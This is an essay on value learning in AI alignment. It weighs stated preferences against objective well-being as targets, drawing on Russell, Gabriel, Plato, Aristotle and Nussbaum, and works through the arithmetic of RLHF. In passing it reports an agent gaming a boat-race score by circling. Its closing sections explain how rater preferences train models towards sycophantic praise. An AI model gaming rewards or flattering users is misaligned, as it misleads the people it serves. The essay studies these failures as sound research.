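# Objective well-being or stated preferences as the target of value learning

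## Value learning and its possible targets

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system work out what it should aim at from evidence about people, so that its designers don't have to specify the aim by hand. The evidence can be almost anything people do, including what they say, what they choose and how they rate the system's replies. Value learning is part of AI alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values or intentions. Such a system needs a target, which is what it should bring about. Much of the debate concerns two possible targets. One is what people say they want, and the other is their well-being, meaning what makes a life go well for the person living it.

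Giving people what they say they want usually also serves their objective well-being. Someone who asks the way to the station, for example, is generally better off for being told. The two targets differ when a person asks for something that will do her no good, though some philosophers deny that this can happen once one has worked out what she really wants.

### Why let a system learn its aim

The worry about hand-written aims is nearly as old as AI. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that machines would soon act too fast for anyone to intervene partway, so people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples is a bottle factory run to maximize output. The owner goes bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six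 months earlier. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", for example, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident.

King Midas is the usual example of the same mistake. He asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and it did, including his food, which he had not thought to exclude. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) pairs this story with a modern one, in which researchers trained an artificial agent to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent scored heavily by going in circles and never finished the race. In both cases, the stated aim left out something that mattered.

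The computer scientist Stuart Russell concludes that designers should stop giving machines fixed objectives. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people define an objective and a machine optimises it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this model a mistake because there is very little chance of stating an objective completely and correctly outside games and laboratories. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes three principles to replace it: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

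Russell makes this precise as an "assistance game" with two players, a person and a machine. The person knows how much she values each outcome (her reward function, R). The machine does not, though its job is to maximise R. It begins with probabilities over the possible versions of R and revises them by Bayes' rule as it observes her behaviour b:

P(R | b) ∝ P(b | R) × P(R)

The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine is considering an act worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the machine instead proposes the act and the person blocks it exactly when it would be bad for her, the expected value is 6, because the bad outcomes are prevented. A machine that was certain of +10 would gain nothing by asking. If she decides wrongly with probability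 e, in either direction, the expected value of proposing falls to 6 − 10e, and the machine does better to act without asking when e is above 0.4. The case for deference therefore depends on how well people judge whatever the machine is trying to promote, and a person may be a better judge of her preferences than of her good.

### Target and evidence

Russell distinguishes the target of value learning from the evidence for it. In his scheme, the target is a person's preferences over complete futures, meaning everything that might happen from now on. The evidence is her behaviour, broadly defined to include choices, commands, requests, permissions and even inaction. Behaviour can be misleading, as when a chess player makes a losing move although she did not want to lose. A machine that assumed she was perfectly rational would set P(losing move | wants to win) at zero and conclude that she wanted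 to lose. To infer her preferences correctly, it needs some account of how people make mistakes, and that account has to come from somewhere other than the record of her moves.

Even with a flawless record, many reward functions would make the observed behaviour optimal. Gabriel cites Andrew Ng and Russell, who identified this problem in 2000. A reward function that values all outcomes equally, for example, makes every behaviour optimal. Gabriel also argues on philosophical grounds that facts about how people behave cannot settle what a system ought to aim at, because people can be mistaken about that.

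Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards the replies that people rate as better, often by having a person choose between two replies. A designer can treat these choices as the target itself, in which case the system succeeds whenever people choose its replies. Or the designer can treat them as evidence of something else, such as what the person would want on reflection or what would be good for them. Under the second interpretation, a reply that is chosen because it flatters the person is a failure, even though the data look the same. RLHF is compatible with both interpretations, and its designers do not always say which they intend.

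In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), from Google and several other institutions, reviewed 94 alignment papers and recorded what each took human values to be. They started from four much-cited papers on training models with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept those that dealt substantively with value alignment. Of the 94, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. Only 9% based values on principles. 87% relied, explicitly or implicitly, on maximising a utility function, which ranks outcomes by assigning each a number.

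Papers that cite the founding work on human feedback naturally lean towards preferences, so the 82% describes that literature better than it describes alignment research as a whole. The readers also disagreed a fair amount. On whether a paper defined value, they gave the same answer 75% of the time, and their average Cohen's kappa was 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa comes out low when nearly all the answers fall on one side, as they did here, so the disagreement is milder than that number suggests. Still, *Understanding the process of human-AI value alignment*, a separate review of 172 articles, supports the general finding, reporting that authors often use the phrase "value alignment" imprecisely. Russell is also inconsistent, wording his first principle with "human values" in Scientific American and "human preferences" elsewhere.

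*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) describes this substitution as part of a "preferentist" approach, which holds that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means satisfying them as far as possible, and that AI systems should align with them. The paper suggests that much of the field holds these views by default, though someone could also reach them through reflection.

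### Six targets and one student

Gabriel's paper has the most useful list of alternatives, which distinguishes six things an assistant might align with. An example shows how much they can differ. A student has an essay due tomorrow, which her teacher set so that the class would learn to write. She pastes the question into an AI assistant and asks for the essay.

| Target | The assistant does… | In the student's case |
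|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what she tells it to do | It writes an essay on the question, possibly one so polished that no teacher would believe it hers |
| Expressed intentions | what she means by the request | It writes an essay she can hand in: the right length, her level, her style |
| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour shows she prefers | It writes the essay, if she has handed in its earlier ones unchanged |
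| Idealised preferences | what she would want if informed and rational | It coaches her if writing well would serve her own aims; otherwise it may well write the essay |
| Interest or well-being | what is best for her, objectively speaking | It coaches her: it asks for a plan, comments on a draft and leaves the sentences to her |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | It declines to write work for her to pass off as her own, and may offer to coach |

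Much technical work aims to make AI systems follow a user's intentions rather than just their literal instructions, and Gabriel thinks this effort is well spent. For this student, it only makes the assistant a better ghostwriter. Her intention may rest on a mistake about what the course is for, and an assistant that serves intentions has no reason to raise that possibility.

Her behaviour is no more reliable a guide. Suppose she has handed in three essays the assistant wrote but also spends her Sundays redrafting short stories without help. She could prefer not to write, not to write essays, or not to write the night before a deadline. Gabriel lists several reasons why people choose against their own good, including ignorance of the consequences, addiction and steep discounting of the future. The last plausibly applies to a student with an essay due in the morning.

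Idealised preferences remove some of these errors. A student who hopes to become a journalist would, if she were informed and thinking clearly, ask for coaching instead of having her essay written for her. But Gabriel, following David Hume, points out that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any goal. A student who wants only the certificate, and has correctly worked out that she will never need to write another essay, would still want this one written for her.

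The assistant has a reason to coach her as well only if its target is well-being. Gabriel's examples of what makes a life go well include education and a sense of self-worth, which both favour letting her do the work. They also include autonomy, which makes it awkward to overrule her. Even with an objective target, then, the assistant has to make judgements. If one more failed essay would mean losing a place on the course, for example, handing something in might serve her better than doing the work herself.

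Well-being is also an incomplete target. Gabriel observes that stealing may be in someone's interest without her being entitled to steal. The student's case also involves classmates who wrote their own essays and a teacher who will assume she wrote hers. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) therefore ask that assistants respond to the claims of users, developers and society together. Gabriel himself proposes a set of principles that combines several of the six targets.

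"Stated preferences", which are not on the list under that name, here include the student's request, what she says she means by it, and a rater's choice between two replies. The rater's choice is included because she is reporting which reply she thinks is better. Smart and colleagues instead trace training on ratings to the economists' theory of revealed preference, because they count a choice as behaviour.

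Russell favours preferences as the target, but he does not think this commits him to having the machine write the essay. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he says that a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie a person's shoelaces, as parents eventually do with a child, because in the long run people do not want to lose their own capabilities. His target is preferences over whole futures, and a request typed at eleven at night is only weak evidence of those. On both his view and the well-being view, the machine should coach the would-be journalist, but the two views differ over the student who wants only the certificate.

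### What well-being consists in

Gabriel's fifth target assumes there is an objective fact about what is best for a person. Philosophers disagree about what that fact would be, and their theories of well-being fall into three families.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. On this view, everything else, including knowledge and friendship, is good for a person only because of how it makes her life feel. So two lives that feel exactly alike are equally good, even if one person's friends are real and the other's are actors. In the student's case, a hedonist would weigh tonight's relief against the later pleasure of being able to write, or the frustration of being unable to.

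Preference-satisfaction theorists, or desire theorists, hold that a person's well-being consists in getting what she wants. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a weaker view, common in economics, that the satisfaction of preferences is a suitable proxy for welfare. An economist who treats preference satisfaction only as evidence of welfare can believe that welfare is something else, and can stop using the proxy where it tracks welfare badly. A desire theorist can do neither, because she thinks welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, perhaps after some correction. For the same reason, she would consider the separate entry for interests in Gabriel's list redundant.

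Objective theorists hold that some things are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Most offer a list, and Gabriel's includes health, security, nutrition, shelter and social relationships besides the goods already mentioned. He connects it with the work on human capabilities by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who measure how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be. On this view, the student who wants only the certificate can be missing something that is good for her even though she doesn't want it.

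### Hypothetical and categorical standards

The last two families apply different kinds of standards. A hypothetical standard, such as "if you want to write well, practise", applies to a person only if she wants something, and stops applying if she no longer wants it. A categorical standard applies to her whatever she wants. "Learning to write is good for you" is categorical if it remains true of a student who has no use for writing and no wish to learn.

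The terms are Immanuel Kant's, and Gabriel draws a related contrast between Hume's and Kant's views of rationality. Hume thought that we use reason to find the means to our ends, but not to choose the ends themselves. Kant, and later philosophers such as Derek Parfit, thought that we can also use reason to judge which ends are worth having. The standard example is a person who devotes his life to counting the blades of grass in a field, sacrificing his health and his relationships. If he counts accurately and knows what he is giving up, a follower of Hume would find no fault in his reasoning, but a follower of Kant would say that he has made a mistake because the goal is worthless.

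On a preference-satisfaction theory, what is good for the student depends on what she wants or would want, so the standard is hypothetical. On an objective theory, the standard is categorical, meaning that it applies whatever she wants. Hedonism is also categorical in this sense, since it counts pleasure as good for her even if she would rather have a hard life and a great novel. Neither kind of standard determines what an assistant may do, because one can believe that coaching is better for her and also that the decision is hers.

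Gabriel prefers not to rely on either side of the dispute between Hume and Kant. He argues that well-being is a safer target because most people accept that it has certain core elements, whereas they disagree deeply about which ends reason requires. But people can agree on these elements for different reasons. Two people might both include education, one because nearly everyone turns out to want what it brings, and the other because it is good for people whether or not they want it. They will give the same advice about almost every student, but disagree about a student who does not want to learn.

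## Aristotle's medical analogy and the categorical standard

Plato and Aristotle both thought that something can be good for a person who does not want it, and they explained this by comparing it to medicine. A bitter drink can do a patient good even if she hates it. If living well is like being healthy in this respect, learning to write could be good for a student who wants only a certificate. The standard for living well would then be categorical, meaning that it applies to people whatever they want. But the comparison is less exact than it looks, and Aristotle accepted only part of it.

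### The cook and the doctor

A famous version comes from Plato's *Gorgias* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1925), a dialogue in which Socrates argues about rhetoric with people who teach or admire it. Socrates denies that rhetoric is an art. He calls it a knack for gratifying people and a branch of flattery, and he lists four such knacks, each imitating a genuine art:

| Cares for | Art | Imitation |
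|---|---|---|
| Body | Gymnastics | Self-adornment |
| Body | Medicine | Cookery |
| Soul | Legislation | Sophistry |
| Soul | Justice | Rhetoric |

People who practise the arts aim at the best condition of body or soul, while those who practise the imitations aim at whatever is most pleasant at the moment and pass it off as best. A cook, for example, pretends to know which foods are good for the body. Socrates thinks a doctor would starve to death if he had to compete with a cook on that question before boys, or before men as foolish as boys.

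Later in the dialogue the competition becomes a trial. The cook prosecutes the doctor before a jury of children, accusing him of cutting and burning them, starving them and making them drink bitter things, and reminds them of the treats he gave them. The doctor can truthfully answer only that he did it for their health, and Socrates predicts a loud outcry. Plato wrote this after a jury had condemned the real Socrates to death, and his Socrates expects the same treatment as the doctor if he ever comes to court, because he tells the Athenians what is best for them instead of what they enjoy hearing.

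The children in the story are right about which of the two men they enjoyed more, but they wrongly assume that he is also the one who did them good. The story shows that people can approve of what doesn't benefit them and disapprove of what does, so a person who depends on approval has a reason to become a cook.

It is less helpful about how to recognise a doctor, since Plato tells the reader which man is which. Socrates even admits that it often takes a doctor or a trainer to see that someone who looks healthy is not. His test is that a doctor has studied the patient's nature and the reasons for the treatment, and can explain both, while a cook has studied neither. But a good explanation is not enough, because Greek doctors could explain at length why they bled and purged people, and these treatments harmed some of their patients.

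### What Aristotle took from medicine

Aristotle was the son of a court physician, as Anthony Kenny notes in the introduction to his translation of the *Eudemian Ethics* (2011). Aristotle uses medical examples throughout both that work and the *Nicomachean Ethics* to make several different points.

Aristotle writes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (III.3) that we deliberate about how to achieve our ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. He assumes that he should, and works backwards from health until he reaches something he can do now. This sounds like Hume's view that reason determines the means but not the ends, and Russell is among those who have read it that way. Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-centered AI*, disagree. They point out that Aristotle elsewhere requires a good deliberator to aim at what is actually best for a human being. On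 their reading, we deliberate about what an end consists in as well as what would bring it about. They compare this to the work of a geometer who wants to inscribe a square in a circle and needs steps that amount to a proper construction. If the figure could not be constructed, no such steps would exist. In the same way, they argue, nobody can deliberate well in pursuit of a bad end.

The doctor is an odd example for either side. He does not ask whether to heal, because healing is his job, but he may well ask whether to give up medicine and farm. No job sets the goal of a person's life in this way, though Aristotle thought that being human does.

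In the next chapter (III.4), Aristotle asks whether people wish for what is good or for what seems good to them. If they can wish only for what is good, then a man who chooses badly did not wish for what he chose. Socrates accepts something close to this in the *Gorgias*, where he says that despots do whatever they think best but practically nothing that they wish. If people wish for what seems good, then nothing is by nature worth wishing for, and opposite things can be equally worth wishing for if they appeal to different people. Aristotle answers that each person wishes for what seems good to her, but only a good person reliably sees what is good. He compares this with bodily health. Truly wholesome things are wholesome for people in good condition, while other things are wholesome for the sick, and the same is true of what is bitter, sweet, hot or heavy.

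Translators disagree about what Aristotle says of the sick, because the Greek clause has no verb of its own. Some write that other things *are* wholesome for sick people, and others that sick people *find* other things wholesome. On the first reading, an invalid who lives on broth is eating correctly. On the second, she is mistaken, like someone with a fever to whom honey tastes bitter. Aristotle's argument about wishing requires the second reading, because he compares the sick person with a bad person, to whom anything might look good. But he also believed that the sick need different things. In the *Eudemian Ethics* (VIII.3) he remarks that wealth and honour do a foolish or unjust man no good, just as a healthy person's diet does not benefit an invalid.

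The right diet also varies among the healthy. In II.6, Aristotle supposes that ten pounds of food is too much for someone and two pounds too little. A trainer should not automatically order six pounds, the arithmetical mean, because that would be "too little for Milo", a famous wrestler, and too much for a beginner. In X.9 he adds that rest and fasting help most people with a fever but perhaps not a particular patient, and that a boxing coach does not teach every pupil the same style. An objective standard therefore need not prescribe the same thing to everyone. Milo needs more food than the beginner, even if he wishes he needed less.

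Milo could, however, change his dietary needs by giving up wrestling. He needs so much meat because he wrestles, and "eat more if you want to wrestle" is a hypothetical standard. The example is therefore compatible with the view that a person's good depends on what she most wants. To derive a categorical standard from it, Aristotle needs a further claim about what is good for Milo whether or not he wrestles.

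Aristotle comes closest to stating the standard itself in the last chapter of the *Eudemian Ethics* (VIII.3), where he uses the word *horos*, a limit or boundary marker. A doctor has a *horos* for judging what is healthy for a body and how much of it is enough. Aristotle says a good person also needs one for deciding how much to want of things like money and good fortune. Telling her to choose as reason directs is correct but no more helpful than telling a patient to take whatever medicine prescribes. Telling an AI system to do whatever is good for people would be open to the same complaint. Aristotle's answer is that the right amount is whatever best promotes the contemplation of "the god", and that any excess or shortage that hinders this is bad.

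Scholars disagree about whether this god is a divine being or the intellect in each of us. On either interpretation, few people would give it as their reason for wanting more or less money. Kenny writes in his introduction that the *Eudemian Ethics* identifies happiness with the exercise of all the virtues, moral as well as intellectual, which makes the passage seem less extreme. Contemplation may therefore be the standard only for how much wealth and luck to pursue, with courage and fairness worth having regardless.

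### The argument in premises

Aristotle never assembled these remarks into a single argument. Combined with Plato's trial, they suggest this one:

1. Health is a fact about the patient that her wishes do not settle.
2. The aim of medicine is health.
3. Living well is to a person as health is to a body.
4. So whoever serves a person should aim at her living well.

The conclusion is too broad. A taxi driver who takes a passenger to the casino she asked for is neither a bad driver nor a flatterer. Plato complained about cooks who pose as doctors, and the driver doesn't pose as anything. At most, the argument covers people who take on, or claim to take on, some responsibility for how another person's life goes, such as parents, teachers and close friends. People use AI assistants both like the driver and like a teacher or close friend, sometimes within the same conversation.

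### Is health a plain fact?

A patient with a burst appendix is ill even if she insists that she is fine. The philosopher Christopher Boorse gave the best-known defence of the idea that such facts about health involve no values. In the 1970s he argued that a healthy organism is one whose parts all work at least as efficiently as is typical for its species, sex and age. He took the work of a part to be whatever it normally contributes to survival and reproduction. On this account, one could in principle discover who is healthy in the same way one discovers who is tall.

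Critics reply that doctors have never used the word so neutrally. The American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, and no discovery about survival and reproduction prompted the change. Many Deaf people deny that anything is wrong with them, although they hear less than is typical. Judgements about which differences count as disorders seem to depend partly on what people think a good life requires.

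Boorse can answer that the psychiatrists misapplied the concept. But a neutral concept of health would be of little use to Aristotle. Infertility is a malfunction on Boorse's account, yet a woman who never wanted children may be glad of it, and nothing in the biology shows that she is wrong. If health is only typical functioning, we need a further claim that typical functioning is good for her, and that is the sort of claim the analogy was supposed to explain.

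If health is instead value-laden, the premise survives in a weaker form. Human wishes and values in general may have helped to settle what counts as diabetes and why it matters, but once that is settled, a particular patient cannot stop having diabetes by not minding it. This weaker premise is still enough to explain what was wrong with the children's verdict.

There is also some doubt about whether doctors aim only at health. Leon Kass, in *Regarding the End of Medicine*, thinks they should. When a doctor does something merely because the patient wants it, however reasonably, Kass calls it "indulgence or gratification" rather than medicine, which is roughly Socrates' distinction between the doctor and the cook. He allows a doctor to sweeten a nasty drug because this helps with healing, but thinks patients' desires as consumers should be served by somebody else, if anyone. This is hard to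 reconcile with ordinary practice. A doctor who prescribes the contraceptive pill interferes with a healthy function because her patient has asked her to, and most people regard this as medicine. Kass is better read as proposing what doctors ought to do than as describing what they do.

Kass's proposal also supports the analogy less than it may seem to, because he considers even happiness a false goal for medicine. A doctor who followed him would look after a patient's body and have no professional opinion about the rest of the patient's life. Showing that anyone should look after the rest in the same way requires a separate argument.

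### Does a person have a function?

Aristotle bases his view that a person has an overall condition, as a body has its health, on the function argument of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (I.7). He observes that for anything with a function (*ergon*, its characteristic work), doing well consists in performing that function well. A good flute-player, for example, is one who plays well. He then asks whether it is likely that carpenters, tanners, eyes, hands and feet all have functions while a human being as such has none. To find the human function, he looks for what is unique to people. Plants also grow and feed themselves, and horses and oxen also perceive, which leaves activity that involves reason. He concludes that the human good is to do this well, which means living actively in accordance with virtue over a complete life.

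Critics have challenged almost every step of the argument. Eyes and carpenters have functions, but this does not show that people do, because eyes get their function from the body they belong to and carpenters get theirs from what other people need built. It is also not obvious that what is unique to humans is what matters. In *Morality* (1972), the philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out that someone looking without preconceptions for distinctively human behaviour could equally well choose making fire, having sex in all seasons or killing things for fun. In a 1957 paper, Peter Glassen objected that the argument moves without justification from what makes someone good as a human being to what is good for her. Being a good soldier, for example, may cause someone to die young.

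Philippa Foot tried to rescue the idea in *Natural Goodness* (2001) without assuming that anyone designed people for a purpose. She thought living things can be defective by the standards of their own kind. An oak with shallow roots is defective, and so is a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't hunt with it. Human beings similarly need to be able to keep promises and cooperate, given the way they live. This is plausible for a few very general virtues, but much less plausible as a way to decide whether a particular student ought to learn to write essays, because people can live well in many different ways.

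Aristotle's own use of the idea is a further reason for caution. He held that some people are slaves by nature and better off with masters (*Politics* I.5), and that women's reason lacks authority. He presumably thought he was deriving these conclusions from human nature too.

Even if people have a function, the comparison with health fails in another respect, which Aristotle noticed. A surgeon can make an unconscious patient healthier, but no one can make another person live well while she sleeps, because for Aristotle living well is something one does. Kenny explains that this is why Aristotle refuses to identify happiness with virtue itself. A virtuous person could sleep her whole life away, and no one would call her happy.

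### Experts on living well

Patients defer to doctors partly because the results are visible: other doctors can count how many patients recover and how many die. For whole lives, there are no agreed outcomes to count and no generally accepted way to qualify as an expert on them. Someone might know a good deal about parts of the subject, such as what loneliness or debt does to people, without being in a position to tell a stranger what her life should contain.

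Aristotle's candidate for the expert is the good person, whom he calls "the norm and measure of things". This looks circular if we can identify good people only by their correct judgements. He does avoid the worse mistake of supposing that things are good because such a person thinks so. The good person is a measure in the way a thermometer is, which gives the right temperature when it works but does not make the room warm. But people could check thermometers against ice and boiling water, and Aristotle says little about what to check a good person against.

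Aristotle also sees a limit to expertise that is absent from the contest between the cook and the doctor. In the *Politics* (III.11) he observes that makers are not always the best judges of what they make, much as Plato had said of flute-makers in the *Republic* (Book X). The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook. A person living her life is in some ways like the householder and the guest, because she has information about how it is going that no adviser has, even if she is sometimes wrong about it.

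Aristotle's view of advice is also fairly modest. He says we call in others to help us deliberate on important questions because we do not trust ourselves to decide alone. Medicine and navigation need more deliberation than spelling because they are less exact, and questions about how to live are at least as inexact as medicine. He even grants (X.9) that some people are their own best doctors, through long experience of themselves, though they could not help anyone else.

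### The patient who refuses

In 2002 an English court ruled that a hospital was acting unlawfully by keeping a paralysed woman, known as Ms B, on a ventilator that she wanted switched off. No one doubted that the ventilator was keeping her alive, but the court found that she was able to make the decision and therefore had the right to refuse it.

Such cases refute the assumption that anyone who knows what would make a person healthy may go ahead and do it. They don't refute the claim that health is a fact, since a patient who refuses an operation may accept the diagnosis. The argument's conclusion is about what to aim at, and a doctor can aim at a patient's health by advising, warning and trying to persuade her, and still stop when she says no. Why it would wrong her to continue is a separate and contested question.

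One common reason to respect a patient's refusal of treatment is that health is only one good among several. A Jehovah's Witness who declines a blood transfusion, for example, believes that something matters more than survival, and her doctor has no special competence to say otherwise. This reason does not apply to living well, because anything important enough to justify refusing to live well would already be part of living well. Someone who claimed to know what living well consists in would therefore have taken those other goods into account. If people may still refuse that person's help, it must be for a different reason. Perhaps the decision is theirs even when they get it wrong, or perhaps running their own lives is part of living well.

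Aristotle's ethics can be used to argue that practical wisdom is part of living well. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (VI.12) he raises the objection that people might manage without it, just as they get healthy by obeying doctors without studying medicine. He replies that philosophical wisdom produces happiness by being part of it, as health produces health, and not from outside, as medicine produces health. He adds, about practical wisdom, that someone who does the right things only because the law or another person tells her to is not yet a good person, because she has to choose them for their own sake. So on Aristotle's view, nobody can live well by following instructions without understanding them, even though a patient can recover that way.

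### Nussbaum's medical model

Martha Nussbaum's *The Therapy of Desire* (1994) is about Greek and Roman philosophers who thought of their work as a kind of medicine for human suffering. She uses the comparison to describe a position between two others. On a broadly Platonic view, the standard of a good life is independent of human desires, and would be the same even if no one ever came to want what it recommends. On the opposite view, the standard is whatever people currently believe, and no one can be badly wrong about it. On the medical model, a doctor starts with what hurts and what the patient can no longer do. The doctor can't just obey the patient's immediate wishes, because they may be part of the illness. But the doctor also can't sensibly define perfect health as a condition that every patient, after careful thought, finds painful and useless, because patients' own needs and considered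 judgements help to define what health is.

This fits the value-laden account of health well, and it explains how a standard could correct people without being foreign to them. It also eventually gives the children a say, because if they grow up and none of them ever sees the point of the bitter drinks, this counts against the doctor.

Nussbaum thinks Aristotle accepts part of the medical model, namely that ethical argument should have a practical purpose, answer to what people need and value, and suit the particular case, as the trainer's advice suits Milo. But she thinks he rejects the patient's passive role. A patient need not understand her doctor's reasoning, whereas Aristotle wants his students to examine competing views, including his, and decide what they think. He also refuses to value arguments only for their effects, as one values drugs.

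Sextus Empiricus, a later sceptic who was probably a doctor, recommended giving pupils the weakest argument that would cure them of a belief, as one would prescribe the mildest effective drug. Williams, reviewing Nussbaum's book in the London Review of Books (*Do Not Disturb*), found this extraordinary. He objected that sound arguments are good medicine and that weak ones are likely to make people ill. Not every ancient school made pupils so passive. The Bryn Mawr Classical Review, describing Nussbaum's account, contrasts the hierarchical Epicureans with the Stoics, whose teachers and pupils were more equal.

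Williams had a more basic doubt about whether teachers of philosophy relate to their pupils as therapists do to patients. He also observed that Nussbaum finds a more open-minded and exploratory humanism in Aristotle than some other readers do. There is evidence for those readers' view. The *horos* (standard) of the *Eudemian Ethics*, which refers to god, seems closer to Plato than to a doctor listening to his patients, and Aristotle gives the people he considers natural slaves no part in defining anything. But his insistence that each person must understand and choose for herself is hard to explain on the Platonic interpretation alone.

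### How categorical the standard is

If Aristotle meant only that reason finds means to ends we already have, the standard is hypothetical, and he has no grounds to criticize a student who wants only the certificate. His remark that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal supports this reading, but much of the rest of the *Ethics* counts against it.

On the Platonic reading, the standard is as categorical as it could be. Learning might be good for the student even if she and everyone else would reject it after years of thought. The function argument leads to a slightly weaker standard, on which her good depends on what human beings are like but not on what she or anyone else wants.

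Nussbaum's reading is harder to classify, because the classification depends on whose considered judgements help to define the good. If only the student's own judgements count, the standard is categorical relative to what she wants tonight but hypothetical relative to what she would want after reflection. An adviser could then tell her that she is making a mistake, but would have to withdraw this if she thought it over properly and still didn't care about writing. If the judgements are those of people in general, as with health, her own disagreement doesn't exempt her. Literacy would be good for her because human beings, on reflection, find that they need it, just as her blood sugar is too high whatever she thinks about it. This is the more natural interpretation of a comparison with medicine, and it keeps the standard categorical for any one person, though not for people collectively.

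Aristotle would probably not have tried to argue with her. He opened the *Nicomachean Ethics* by warning that the young are not a suitable audience for lectures on politics, and he expected his listeners to have been well brought up and to care already about living well. For people unmoved by argument, he recommended laws and punishments (X.9).

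## Stated preferences and what training on them produces

The children on Plato's jury convict the doctor because they judge him and the cook by what they enjoyed. Companies that train AI assistants on people's ratings rely on adults, who know much more than children. But raters usually have to judge advice before anyone can see how it turns out, so they too may choose a pleasant reply over a helpful one.

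### How ratings shape a model

RLHF begins with a language model that can already write passable replies. Developers first collect comparisons from many raters on many thousands of requests. For each comparison, a rater reads a request and two replies, then picks the reply she thinks is better.

The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each reply a number r, the reward. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 converts two rewards into the probability that a rater will choose reply A over reply B:

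P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If replies A and B have equal rewards, the probability that a rater chooses A is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's reward rises above B's. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A reward therefore shows how a reply compares with other replies, not whether it is good. If someone asks about chest pain and both replies tell her to sleep it off, the better-written one may still get a high reward.

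Finally, the developers adjust the language model itself so that it produces replies with high rewards. They can't simply maximise the reward, because the reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those that people compared. A language model that strays far from these may end up producing odd text that happens to score well. The developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise:

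average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, one divides each reply's new probability by its old one, takes the logarithm, and averages over the replies the new model gives. The weight β determines how much the distance counts. Real training only approximates the best solution, which is:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

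Suppose the student who redrafts short stories on Sundays asks an assistant whether her latest one is ready to send to a magazine. Reply A says it is superb and she should send it tonight. Reply B says the ending doesn't work and explains why. If 70% of raters prefer A, the formula fits their choices when A's reward exceeds B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Now suppose the starting model gives the two replies equally often and β is 0.5. After training, the odds in favour of A are exp(0.85/0.5), which is (7/3)² or about 5.4 to 1, so the model gives the flattering reply about 84% of the time. Nothing in this calculation depends on whether the story is ready. The result does depend heavily on β and on how the model behaved to begin with:

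| Penalty weight β | Flattering reply after training, if it began at 50% | If it began at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 77% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

When the penalty is small, a preference held by 70% of raters shows up in nearly all of the model's replies. The same would happen if 70% of raters had preferred the criticism, so the bias towards flattery comes from the raters rather than the mathematics.

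The comparisons also leave out how much is at stake for each rater and whether raters differ from each other, both of which matter for well-being. Unless the developers ask how strong each preference is, a rater who slightly prefers the praise counts as much as one who would badly want to know about the ending. The 70% could mean that everyone likes praise on most days, or that seven people in ten always want praise and the other three always want criticism. The formula gives the same gap either way, and in the second case the three who want criticism mostly get praise.

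### How much training still depends on ratings

Developers now also use other kinds of training. They train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and on examples that other models generate from written principles. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) mention such synthetic examples but say that human feedback still plays a central part in the later stages of training. Sharma and McCain, two of the four authors, list Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as their employer, so they are in a position to know, though companies seldom publish how much each kind of training contributes. The calculation above is best read as describing the pressure from ratings, which other training may strengthen or offset.

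### Ratings and clicks

A rating is a stated preference. Social media companies have mostly relied on revealed preferences instead, ranking posts by what people click, share and reply to. Ranking by stated preferences can produce quite different results.

Smitha Milli and colleagues compared users' behaviour with their stated preferences in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They asked Twitter users about posts that the platform's engagement-based algorithm had selected for them and posts they would have seen in reverse-chronological order. The algorithm selected more angry posts and more posts hostile to political opponents. Participants did not prefer the political posts it had chosen based on their behaviour, and said that its selection made them feel worse about the other side.

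The researchers then built a third timeline by ranking the same posts according to what participants said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the timeline based on clicks, but may also have favoured posts that agreed with the participant's own politics. A person can sincerely want only agreement and still be worse off for getting it. Favouring agreement is also a problem in AI assistants.

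### Agreement that pleases

Sycophancy is unfounded agreement or praise that an assistant gives because it pleases the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) provides direct evidence that raters reward it. In a set of human comparisons of the kind used for RLHF, people were more likely to choose a reply if it matched the user's views. People also sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

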